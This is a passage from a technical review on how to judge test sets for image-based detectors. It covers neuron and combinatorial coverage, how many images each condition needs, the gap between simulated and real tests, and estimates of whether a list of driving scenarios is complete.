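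Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested neuron coverage on small classifiers for digits, house numbers, everyday objects and satellite images. They used a program to alter training images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and kept those that the classifier then got wrong. Retraining on the failures that raised neuron coverage produced no significant advantage on any of 11 measures, most of which concern how well a classifier handles deliberately altered images.

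Yang and colleagues also compared this coverage-driven program with two methods that calculate which pixel changes would most increase the network's error. Those methods caused wrong answers significantly more often (p < 0.001), as expected, because they target errors directly, while the coverage-driven program makes random changes and keeps the ones that produce new activity in the network.

The calculated changes and the coverage-driven program exposed different weaknesses. Training a classifier on the failures from one did not fix the failures from the other, even when the group limited the coverage-driven program to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels. A method that finds fewer failures can therefore still be useful if it finds some that another method would miss.

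Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the YOLOv3 detector, using photographs of crowds. They trained it on about 10,000 images and kept 5,000 others for finding failures. A program altered these images and recorded a failure if the detector's average precision, a standard score that combines precision and recall, fell to 60% or less of its value on the original image. A stricter setting required a fall to 30% or less.

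In some runs, an altered image also had to produce higher coverage than the original. The group then retrained the detector with the recorded failures added to its training data. The table shows the average relative improvement in the detector's score. "Attack images" contain small calculated changes that make the detector draw many false boxes.

| Failures used in retraining | Tested on | With coverage rule | Without |
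|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alterations | unaltered images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary alterations | attack images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary alterations | images with noise, blur, etc. | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Attack images | unaltered images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Attack images | attack images | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Attack images | images with noise, blur, etc. | 35.9% | 36.4% |

The detector improved slightly more without the coverage rule in five of the six rows, but these differences are too small to be evidence against coverage. The figures without the rule are averages of only two retrained detectors. For ordinary alterations tested on attack images, those two improved by 58.3% and 68.6%, a larger gap than the one between the averages with and without the rule in any row.

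Size is a problem here too, because the coverage rule rejects some of the failures that the other runs accept, so the detectors retrained with it probably had fewer added images. The score also combines misses with false alarms, and the attack images mainly cause false alarms. The experiment therefore doesn't support the coverage measures, but it also doesn't show how many missed people each of two equal-sized test sets would reveal.

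### Digits with new combinations

The evidence is more favourable when coverage measures image content. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on copies rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether that digit has a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into when an autoencoder compressed it. They counted an image as covered if every pair of its factor values also occurred together in at least one upright image.

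| Rotation | Images not covered | Wrong answers, covered | Wrong answers, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 2% | 4% | 19% |
| 30° | 4% | 24% | 49% |
| 45° | 17% | 51% | 82% |
| 60° | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| 90° | 32% | 79% | 91% |

These are rates, so group size does not distort them. At 15 degrees, 100 images with new combinations would contain about 19 failures, compared with four in 100 covered images. The advantage shrinks at larger angles because the classifier gets most images wrong anyway.

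The combinations seem to help predict wrong answers beyond what the regions alone predict. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in an affected region as not covered, the gap at 45 degrees narrowed to 61% wrong among uncovered images and 45% among covered ones. At 75 and 90 degrees, the covered images had more wrong answers.

However, "covered" here means that a combination was present in the training data. The experiment supports testing combinations missing from the training data, which a tester can identify with set-difference coverage. It doesn't show that raising a test set's coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) will reveal more failures, because most of the added combinations may have been in the training data too.

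The result also depends on one factor, the autoencoder regions. In early trials without them, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors. They added the regions because they needed a factor that changes when a digit rotates, and the other three hardly do. They knew which change they were going to test, but a detector's developer often doesn't know this in advance.

Cody and colleagues present their findings as a rebuttal of Li, Ma and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that a test set's neuron coverage did not correlate with how many of its ordinary images a network got wrong. The rebuttal relies on a comparison across angles. As rotation increases from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy falls from 95% to 17%, and the share of upright combinations missing from the rotated images rises from 4% to 28%. But rotation could cause both changes, just as a test set's size can raise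 both coverage and failures. The comparison within each angle is better evidence, but it concerns properties of images, while Li and colleagues studied neurons, so both groups could be right.

The digit experiments are also a reason to distrust retraining as a measure of a test's value. The images with new combinations caused far more failures, but retraining the classifier on them alone did not improve its accuracy on rotated digits. Mixing them into a random training sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. An image can be a good test and still be poor training data, so the retraining results of Yang and Pavlitskaya cannot show which tests find more failures.

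### A complete library of tests

A tester who runs only a small test set can't know which failures it missed. To avoid this problem, Wan and Wang ran every test in a fixed library and then worked out what smaller sets would have found (*M3-Test*, November 2026). Their study concerns visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture.

The library contains 1,500 questions with their pictures. Wan and Wang altered each picture in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) at four strengths each. They also altered each question in five ways that keep its meaning, such as typing errors and random capitals, again at four strengths each. Each original therefore has 20 altered pictures and 20 altered questions, which combine into 400 joint tests. Four models produced 2.6 million answers in all.

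The results support testing combinations of alterations, because they can reveal failures that single alterations miss. The model Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and in all 40 tests with a single alteration, but it failed at least one test that combined alterations on 155 of them (29%). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, did so on 170 of 658 (26%). Each model failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, so an average failure rate would have hidden how many questions were affected.

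Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 joint tests per question. A pairwise covering array for this library treats the kind and strength of each alteration as four factors and needs exactly 25 tests. The factors have 121 pairs of values between them. For each method, the table shows the share of those pairs that its 25 tests would contain and the share of affected questions found.

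| How the 25 tests are chosen | Pairs covered | Found, Qwen2.5-VL | Found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 73% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 38% | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most | not reported | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays found more failures than random tests, as combinatorial testers would predict. But the strongest alterations found more failures than either, even though they had by far the lowest coverage of the three methods whose coverage is known, because they include only one of the four strengths. The most successful method used the failures of three other models on different pictures, without regard to coverage.

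Test sets with the same size and coverage also differed in how many failures they found. Wan and Wang tried 64 covering arrays, each with 25 tests that covered every pair. On Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found 41% of the affected questions and the best found 61%. The best array still did slightly worse than the strongest alterations.

The handling of duplicate tests probably favored the covering arrays. Many alterations leave a short question unchanged, so about 42% of the library's inputs duplicate another. The program skipped duplicates and moved on to the strongest combinations that remained, and these replacements may explain part of the arrays' lead over random tests. The coverage figures in the table are based on the library's design, so the skipping also makes them only approximate for the tests actually run.

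Testing only the strongest alterations also missed failures. Among questions that passed all 25, 14% failed elsewhere in the library for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. Running 100 tests, in which the picture and question alterations had equal strength, reduced these rates to 8% and 7%. Many of the missed failures were just below maximum strength. Wan and Wang generated the alterations at each strength separately, so a stronger typing error might fall on a different, less important word.

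Most of the failures were real. When the researchers reran the tests that both Qwen models had failed, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests failed on a rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57.

The successful history-based method also needs results from other models, which the count of 25 tests does not include. Collecting those results from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 model calls, so the method best suits a developer who has already tested earlier versions thoroughly. At 10 tests per question, the method found about 70% of the affected questions, while the strongest alterations found about 30%. By 200 tests, the methods found nearly the same number.

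This study is the most direct evidence so far on equal-sized test sets, but unlike the model it tested, a detector receives no written question and can find one person in an image while missing another. The study's artificial alterations also have a natural order of strength, unlike conditions such as a pedestrian's clothing or direction of travel. The study does suggest that coverage is a reasonable way to choose tests when testers know nothing about where failures occur, and that even crude knowledge of this can be more useful than coverage.

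### An experiment on detectors

None of these studies counts the separate failure regions that equal-sized test sets reveal in a detector. Two experiments described earlier did compare test sets of equal size. Hüger compared selections of 200 frames each, but the scoring favoured the risk-based selection. Tuncali and colleagues gave each search method 200 simulations, but rewarded the methods for coming close to a near miss.

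A better experiment would start with a large pool of street images that none of the detectors had seen in training. People would label every pedestrian and record the conditions, including light, weather, distance and how much of the person is visible. Researchers would then run several current detectors on the whole pool, at confidence thresholds fixed in advance. As in Wan and Wang's library, they would know every miss before comparing test sets. The detectors should be good enough that most images contain no miss, unlike the detector in Hüger's trial.

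Next, they would group each detector's misses into failure regions. They could reasonably start with the clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, but with two changes. The features used to group the misses should come from a network that was not used to choose the test sets. A cluster should also count as a failure region only if the detector often misses similar pedestrians, which requires checking the similar pedestrians it detected as well. Otherwise a few unlucky misses could be counted as a region.

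Each of the five views would then choose sets of, say, 500 pedestrians from the pool.

| View | How it would choose the 500 |
|---|---|
| Combinations of conditions | include every available pair of conditions, then meet quotas |
| Described scenarios | include as many listed scene-graph patterns as possible |
| Internal activity | add the images that most increase coverage around each labelled person |
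| Real use | draw at random in the proportions expected in use |
| Expected failures | take the highest risk scores, with quotas for each slice |

The comparison should also include geometric diversity and a selection based on other detectors' misses, since these did best in the studies of classifiers and question answering. Each method would need to produce many different test sets, perhaps 50, by choosing at random wherever its rule allows, because a single covering array could, by chance, perform as well or as badly as the best or worst of Wan and Wang's 64.

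The main result would be the number of failure regions with at least one miss in the test set. Suppose a region contains 0.5% of the pedestrians in the pool, and the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians in that region. A random set of 500 pedestrians would have about a 53% chance of including at least one of these misses, compared with 97% for a set chosen to include ten pedestrians from the region. If a coverage criterion leads testers to choose more pedestrians from such regions, 50 sets per method should be enough to show a difference of this size.

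That would show which method works best, but a method could win for reasons other than its coverage. To test coverage itself, researchers would use one criterion to build sets of 500 with 60%, 80% and 100% coverage and compare the number of regions found. They would have to keep other things equal, such as the share of night images, because a set with higher coverage will usually contain more rare conditions, which may be harder for the detector. If the number of regions still rose with coverage across several detectors, that would be good evidence that higher coverage finds more failures. If it did not, a high coverage figure would describe what the tests included but would be a poor predictor of how many failures they would find.

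The methods also differ in how much labelling they require. Selecting by conditions requires someone to record the conditions in every candidate image, while measuring internal coverage around each person requires bounding boxes. Researchers should report the number of regions found per hour of labelling as well as per 500 pedestrians, because a method that performs best on a fully labelled pool may require too much labelling when no such pool exists.

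Using a pool of recorded images puts coverage of conditions at a disadvantage, because the pool lacks combinations that no camera captured. A second trial could fill this gap by applying 400 combinations of artificial changes, such as blur, darkness and added rain, to each of 1,500 labelled street images. The pedestrians would stay in the same places, so the existing bounding boxes would still be correct, although people would need to check that the pedestrians were still visible. At 50 images a second, a detector would process all 600,000 altered images in under four hours.

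## How far can a few images stand for a combination of conditions?

Most combination criteria count a combination, such as a distant pedestrian on a wet night, as covered once the test set contains one image of it. These criteria assume that a detector's failures depend on only a few listed conditions at once, so a tester can skip most complete combinations. They also assume that a detector performs similarly on images with the same listed conditions, so one image can stand for the rest. Records of software failures support the first assumption for hand-written code, but both assumptions require separate evidence for detectors.

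### Taking combinations out of the training data

In 2024, Lanus, Lee and others tested which conditions matter to a model that finds aircraft in satellite images. They used a public dataset whose real images contain 14,707 labelled aircraft (*RarePlanes*, 2020). For each run, they left one combination of conditions out of the training data, trained a new model, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination (Lanus and Freeman). All runs used the same test set, which contained every combination of the chosen number of conditions.

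An excluded combination may be difficult regardless of what the training data contain. The statistical analysis in May 2024 slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman accounts for both the condition that a run excluded and whether the training data covered the test images. The table gives the resulting p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

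| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Type of landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Satellite's maximum viewing angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Seven of the ten p-values are below the usual limit of 0.05. But making ten comparisons raises the odds of a low value by chance, and only landscape and hour of day are below 0.005, a limit that allows for this. A control comparison seems to have shown no effect (0.42 for precision and 0.90 for recall), which is reassuring.

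The aircraft are also not fully independent, because all those in a scene share the same hour, season and resolution. According to AWS's *RarePlanes* page, the real images come from 253 satellite scenes, with an average of 58 aircraft per scene. If the analysis treated the aircraft as independent, the true p-values are higher.

The experiment identifies conditions that matter, but not how many must occur together for the model to miss an object. To find out, the group could remove a triple, such as low-resolution images of forest at dawn, from the training data while keeping every pair within it. If the model still did as well on that triple as one trained on it, covering pairs would be enough in that case. Five conditions with three values each give 270 triples to try, compared with 90 pairs.

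Each removal would also need several training runs. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, used the same dataset to work out how many snowy and snow-free images to collect, since white planes are harder to find on snow. Even when the number of snowy images is fixed, each random draw selects different images and gives a model with a different accuracy, so they trained on several draws for each mix.

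### What makes a detector miss a pedestrian

Newer studies of pedestrian detectors mostly compare miss rates one condition at a time. Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture as well as hidden joints and side views. Averaged over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was about 27% for people with their legs straight and together and about 20% for people with their legs apart or bent, a difference of 6.8 percentage points. People waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs together. The miss rate was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with bent arms.

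The group then repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels, about half the total. The gaps for legs, arms and direction changed by less than 1.5 points. Because the full set includes these taller people, the gaps would differ about twice as much between taller and shorter people, but still by less than three points. Posture and size therefore seem to act almost independently, which suits combinatorial testing.

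Other errors depend on several conditions together. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that detectors were less precise on darker-skinned people in low light. Another detector mistook a purple coupé for a suitcase on a foggy morning, an error that may have depended on four conditions: the type of car, its colour, the weather and the time of day. So the first assumption may hold for most misses but not in some narrow failure regions.

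The posture results count against the second assumption. None of the ten factors in Bosch's domain model describes a person's legs, arms or direction, so two images can match on all ten and still show people whom a detector misses at different rates.

A listed value can also be too broad. Suppose a tester records each pedestrian as "fully visible" or "partly visible". Feifel and colleagues list results for seven detectors from 2018 to 2020. The detectors' log-average miss rates were 8% to 13% for people who were 65% to 90% visible, and 44% to 53% for people who were less visible. Both groups would count as "partly visible", so one image from the easier group would cover that value even if the test set had none from the harder group.

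*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a similar gap between extremes. A detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI, a public driving dataset, and 3% of visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres compared with 13.2), so distance may explain part of the difference.

### One image or 59

If a detector misses someone in 5% of the images of one combination, a single image reveals the problem with probability 0.05. For a 95% chance of at least one miss among $n$ independent images, the tester needs

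$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4,$$

or 59 images. A rate of 5% is realistic. The best of Khoshkdahan and colleagues' eight detectors missed 5.6% of all pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25.

The table applies the calculation to Bosch's 21 test descriptions, which cover every pair of conditions, and to all 9,216 complete combinations.

| Miss rate in the combination | Images needed | For 21 descriptions | For 9,216 combinations |
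|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 105 | 46,080 |
| 20% | 14 | 294 | 129,024 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,239 | 543,744 |
| 1% | 299 | 6,279 | 2,755,584 |

The last two columns cover the cases where the first assumption holds and where it fails. If every weakness depends on at most two conditions, 1,239 images give each weakness with a 5% miss rate a 95% chance of showing up. If weaknesses can depend on all ten conditions, the tester needs 543,744 images. The total is 4,307 if they depend on at most three conditions and 12,390 if they depend on at most four. A team could photograph and label 1,239 scenes, and perhaps 12,390, but would need a simulator to produce half a million specified street scenes.

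Many pairs occur in several of the 21 descriptions, so images of different descriptions can count toward the same pair. This saves very few images, because each image shows only one of the 20 pairings of street condition with time of day, and 59 images of each pairing come to 1,180. The tester gains more by generating 59 different covering arrays than by photographing the same 21 descriptions 59 times. Each pair still gets at least 59 images, but the other eight conditions vary among them, and the set includes many triples that a single array would leave out.

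The 95% applies to each weakness separately. If all 21 descriptions had a miss rate of 5%, the chance of seeing at least one miss for each would be only about 35%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 118 images per description, or 2,478 in total.

The images also have to be independent. In *Occlusion for Free*, the detector's 26 correct detections of heavily hidden pedestrians at 5 to 10 metres involved only ten people. Images taken at the same place could have a similar problem. Suppose a detector misses everyone at one junction in 20, perhaps because of the background, and nobody elsewhere. Its miss rate is 5%, but 59 images from one randomly chosen junction have only a 5% chance of including a miss, the same as a single image.

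Within each combination, the tester also has to sample people as they occur in real use, rather than choose convenient examples. If 80% of the people in a combination are easy to detect, with a miss rate of 1%, and the other 20% are difficult, with a miss rate of 21%, the average miss rate is 5%. A random sample of 59 people then has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. If the tester instead hires 59 actors who all resemble the easy group, the chance falls to 45%.

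Even 59 good images give only a rough estimate of how bad a weakness is. If the detector misses one person in 59, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 9%. If it misses nobody, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 5%. That limit may be enough when looking for gross weaknesses, but it supports only a very weak safety claim for pedestrians on a wet night.

### Execution, infection and propagation

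Ordinary programs have a version of this problem, because a test can run a faulty line and still pass. Stefani and colleagues take their three requirements for revealing a fault from a model by Voas: execution of the faulty code, infection of the program's state with a wrong value, and propagation of that value to the output. The chance that a randomly chosen test reveals the fault is

$$P(\text{execution})\times P(\text{infection}\mid\text{execution})\times P(\text{propagation}\mid\text{infection}).$$

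Suppose a program should calculate a car's braking distance as $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is speed and $a$ is a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but the programmer typed $2v/(2a)$. At 2 metres per second, both formulas give 0.4 metres, so the test executes the fault without infecting the program's state. At 10 metres per second, the correct answer is 10 metres, but the faulty formula gives 2. If a pedestrian is 1 metre away, the car brakes with either formula, so the error does not propagate. The car wrongly fails to brake only if the pedestrian is between 2 and 10 metres away.

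Every image executes the same code in a network, so testers learn very little from checking which code has run. Covering a bin is a reasonable equivalent, because the tests then include at least one input from the region where a weakness might lie.

Infection is harder to define for a neural network because nobody can say what a particular filter should have produced for a pedestrian in fog, whereas an engineer can say what a braking distance should have been. Testers could compare the filter's output with its output for a clear image of the same person, but a difference is not necessarily an error, since fog changes the image.

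Propagation carries over best. Fog may lower a detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector still reports the pedestrian and the test passes, but with a threshold of 0.5, it misses the pedestrian in the same image. A tester who records only passes and misses would overlook the drop in confidence at the lower threshold, even though it is a warning sign.

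Recording the confidence scores can therefore reduce the number of images needed. Suppose the scores for one combination are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector misses about 5% of people, so a pass-or-miss test needs 59 images. If scores elsewhere average 0.8, ten images are enough to show that something is wrong, because the average of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.05. As in a search for failures, the tester has to read the scores before the threshold removes any boxes, and should count a person with no box as zero. This method finds combinations in which the detector is generally unsure, but not those in which it is confident about 95% of people and misses the rest.

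### Rendering the missing images

A simulator or image generator could supply the 543,744 images, and a detector running at 50 images a second would process them in about three hours. RarePlanes already contains about 43 synthetic aircraft for each real one. Synthetic images can fill the gaps in a test set only if a detector fails on them when it would fail on real ones.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It distinguishes two kinds of error. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the system passes tests that it would fail on the road. A simulator that is harder than reality, or inaccurate in some other way, creates false alarms. When testing for missed pedestrians, false confidence is much worse, since a false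 alarm only takes up some of an engineer's time.

The reviewed studies contain less evidence on this than their number suggests. Camera perception is a target of 56 of them, and 41 use generated or altered content to make simulations more realistic. But many measure how closely simulated images resemble real ones, and a difference between the images affects the test result only if it changes what the system does and that changes the result. Better image quality may not change the system's behaviour, and a small discrepancy can reverse a result close to the pass limit. According to the review, a network's internal activity can also differ between real and synthetic images that look alike to people. Only eight studies report a pass rate or a rate of human takeovers. Some date from 2018, so their results may understate how well today's generators perform.

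Even matching miss rates would not be enough. In a hypothetical example, a tester photographs 200 street scenes, reproduces each one in a simulator and runs the detector on both versions.

| | Missed in the real image | Found in the real image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in simulation | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Found in simulation | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The miss rate is 5% in both versions, and the two agree on 94% of the scenes. But the simulation reproduced only four of the ten real misses, and six of the ten simulated misses did not occur in the real version. Agreement is high mainly because most scenes are easy. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the versions would still agree on about 90% of scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical tests that report this whole table separately for routine scenes and those close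 to the pass limit.

Rendering more images does not correct a simulator's systematic errors. If its wet roads lack the reflections that confuse a detector, the detector will pass whether it is tested on 59 renderings of a wet night or 59,000. The calculation of 59 images also assumes that they are drawn from the real variety within a combination, but a simulator with 20 pedestrian models can show only 20 different pedestrians.

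Using simulation to fill gaps is also circular. Testers need simulated images for the combinations that have no real images, so they cannot check the simulated ones directly. A tester with photographs of wet days and dry nights can check the simulator on both, but relying on it for wet nights assumes that nothing new happens when rain and darkness occur together, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

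Simulated images are much better for finding possible weaknesses in a detector than for ruling them out. If a detector misses pedestrians in rendered snow at dusk, the developer knows which real images to collect next. If the detector finds them all, snow at dusk should stay on the list of gaps until someone has checked it with real images.

### What to measure

To test for variation within a combination, researchers could choose about 20 combinations and photograph several hundred different people in each, at many places. They would then split each combination by something the list omits, such as posture or clothing, and compare the miss rates of the two halves. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 2% and 8% with 80% probability takes about 200 people in each half. The check therefore needs about 400 images per combination, roughly seven times the 59 that are enough if images in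 a combination are assumed to behave alike. Stefani and colleagues recommend a similar check after merging conditions, in which testers temporarily divide the ranges more finely and see whether new critical behaviour appears.

The same photographs could help show how many conditions a miss depends on. Researchers would fit one statistical model that predicts misses from single conditions and pairs, and another that also includes triples, then test both on held-out photographs. If including triples improved the predictions for several current detectors, pairwise test sets would be too coarse. Otherwise, testers could justify using 1,239 images much more easily than they can today, at least for the conditions studied. They would still need to search separately for rare failure regions, since a few purple coupés would hardly affect either model's fit.

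For simulation, the most useful number is the share of real misses that a simulator reproduces. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 96 real misses. At a 5% miss rate, finding that many would mean photographing and reconstructing about 1,900 scenes. It would take less work to run the detector on existing recordings, then reconstruct only 96 scenes with misses and a similar number without. Researchers should repeat this for each kind of condition, because a simulator that reproduces misses in darkness may not reproduce them well in rain.

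## Can the conditions that matter be listed and recognised in advance?

Coverage of conditions is always measured against a list. Bosch's 21 tests contain every pair of values from ten factors, but none of those factors records whether a person is carrying an umbrella. If a detector misses people under umbrellas, the tests may never show it, and their coverage is still 100%. Measures of the detector's internal activity don't need a list, but testers can't use them to identify what kind of image is missing. Testers who rely on a list therefore need evidence that it contains the conditions that matter, and that the people or programs tagging the images can recognise them.

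### Rare conditions and growing lists

Engineers have tried to write thorough lists, including one that Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik published in 2019 as *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* But many conditions are too rare for anyone to think of, yet common when added together. If 1,000 unlisted conditions each appear in one image in a million, a car meets one of them every 1,000 images on average. At one image every ten metres, that is once every 10 km.

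*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) calls this long tail of rare events the core obstacle to large-scale use of autonomous vehicles. The paper's ontology sorts unusual cases, known as corner cases, into six levels.

| Level | Example for a camera |
|---|---|
| Hardware | a dead pixel |
| Physical | dirt on the lens, overexposure |
| Domain | a move from Europe to the United States |
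| Object | an animal |
| Scene | people on a billboard |
| Scenario | a person breaking a traffic rule |

The levels help a tester think of lenses and billboards as well as weather, but the tester still has to come up with the specific cases. The ontology has a "Misc" class to which a designer can add any object that has a 3D model, so it can represent a kangaroo, but only if someone thinks to include one. A test set with one unusual object would cover "Misc" while leaving out every other unusual object.

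The usual reply is that a list can grow. Engineers add conditions that test drives or accidents reveal, and language models can propose more. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) describe a loop for city trucks and trams that compares the required conditions with the recorded ones, plans drives to fill the gaps, and repeats. Their list grew when the vehicle changed, because low bridges and overhanging branches matter to a truck and are largely absent from existing datasets. Drivers can use maps to find low bridges, but roadworks are harder to find because datasets rarely label them and no comparable database lists their locations.

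Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, let recorded data define the operational design domain (ODD), because experts' descriptions are often incomplete. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gives nearby conditions a membership value $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, and a condition belongs to the ODD if the combined value

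$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

reaches a threshold. Two neighbours that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. New recordings can extend the domain without anyone rewriting it. But they extend it only along quantities that the engineers chose to record. If nobody records umbrellas, no amount of data will add them.

### How many scenarios before the list is complete?

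Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat a list of scenario types like an album of football stickers. A collector wants to know how many random stickers it takes to fill the album, which mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem. The tester's album has an unknown number of spaces, so the method adds one:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
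2. Add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the hypothetical one, has appeared. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of the simulations. If the real dataset is larger than this and has revealed no further type, stop collecting.

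In one invented example, a developer has collected 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. If an unseen type occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, the 99% figure is 46,561, which is below 50,000, so the list passes. If it occurs once in 100,000, the figure is 512,982, and the developer has to keep collecting.

When the unseen type is much rarer than the known ones, the simulation adds little to the $3/n$ rule. With 15 known types and $p_{\text{new}}$ at one in 1,000, the 95% figure is 2,991 scenarios, and the rule gives about 3,000. The 95% also applies to only one unseen type. Suppose there are 100 unlisted types, each occurring once in 10,000 scenarios. After 30,000 scenarios, a developer would on average have missed five of them, and the chance of having seen them all would be below 1%.

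### The Good-Turing estimate

A better estimate for many rare types comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types seen exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of these among $n$ independent frames, then

$$\text{chance that the next frame shows a new type}\approx\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 40 scenario types each appeared exactly once in 10,000 frames, the chance is 40/10,000, or about 0.4%.

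To see why this works, take a type with probability $p_i$. It appears exactly once in $n$ frames with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is the chance that a frame shows a type absent from $n-1$ other frames. In the example with 100 unlisted types, about 15 would appear exactly once in 30,000 scenarios, so the estimate is 0.05%. The five types still missing have a combined probability of 0.05% too.

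If 20 other types appeared twice in the 10,000 frames, the 95% range around the 0.4% estimate is roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing types, because a total of 0.4% could mean 40 types that each occur once in 10,000 frames or 400 that each occur once in 100,000.

Both methods assume that the frames or scenarios are independent, but frames from the same video clip are strongly correlated. Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 200 clips of 50 frames each, and each of the 40 rare types fills one clip. No type then appears in exactly one frame, so the formula gives a zero chance that the next frame contains a new type. Counting clips instead gives a chance of 40/200, or 20%, that the next clip does.

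The data must also come from the places and conditions where the detector will work. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios found in the mountains. Similarly, German recordings could pass either test but contain no kangaroos, so passing would not show that the data are adequate for Australia. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found more than 600 real-world driving datasets from nearly 50 countries, but most research relies on a few of them. When they tried a recent general-purpose image model on less popular datasets, it failed to identify some regional types of emergency vehicle.

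Finally, somebody has to notice when a type is new. One of Hauer and colleagues' examples uses city data that other researchers had sorted by hand into six predefined types, so adding more data could not reveal a seventh.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the types. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied Hauer's method to about 14,000 situations from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network grouped the situations into categories.

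| Categories | Scenarios needed, $p_{\text{new}}$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p_{\text{new}}$ = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

At one in 1,000, the same recordings are sufficient with 64 categories but insufficient with 128, because finer categories include rarer ones and the simulation has to run until those appear too. A developer could therefore pass by merging categories, at the risk of grouping situations that a detector handles differently. The category frequencies don't match real traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data to contain about equal numbers of cars staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right.

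### De Gelder's two questions

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two ways a list of scenarios can be incomplete. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios contain everything relevant in the operational design domain (ODD), and Type II coverage measures whether they account for everything relevant in the recordings.

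For Type I, they take a set $L$ of tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left", and a set $C$ of scenario categories, such as "cut-in". If $N(l,c)$ scenarios of category $c$ carry tag $l$, and the tester wants at least $n$ of each, then

$$\text{tag coverage}=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{c\in C}\min\bigl(n,N(l,c)\bigr).$$

The simplest Type II measure is the share of recorded moments that fit at least one category. Another is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario.

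The group tried these on highD with 18 tags and ten categories, treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so Type I coverage was 100% for $n=10$. Yet only about 75% of the recorded moments fitted any category, which a developer who looked only at Type I coverage would not have known.

The gap was harmless in this case, and adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the 75% to 100%. But vague categories could also bring the measure to 100%, which is a weakness. For example, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" would together describe every moment. Falsely detected scenarios also raise the figure. The measure based on road users is harder to satisfy with vague categories. It fell sharply when de Gelder and colleagues included vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and no category gave a main role to a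 vehicle two lanes away.

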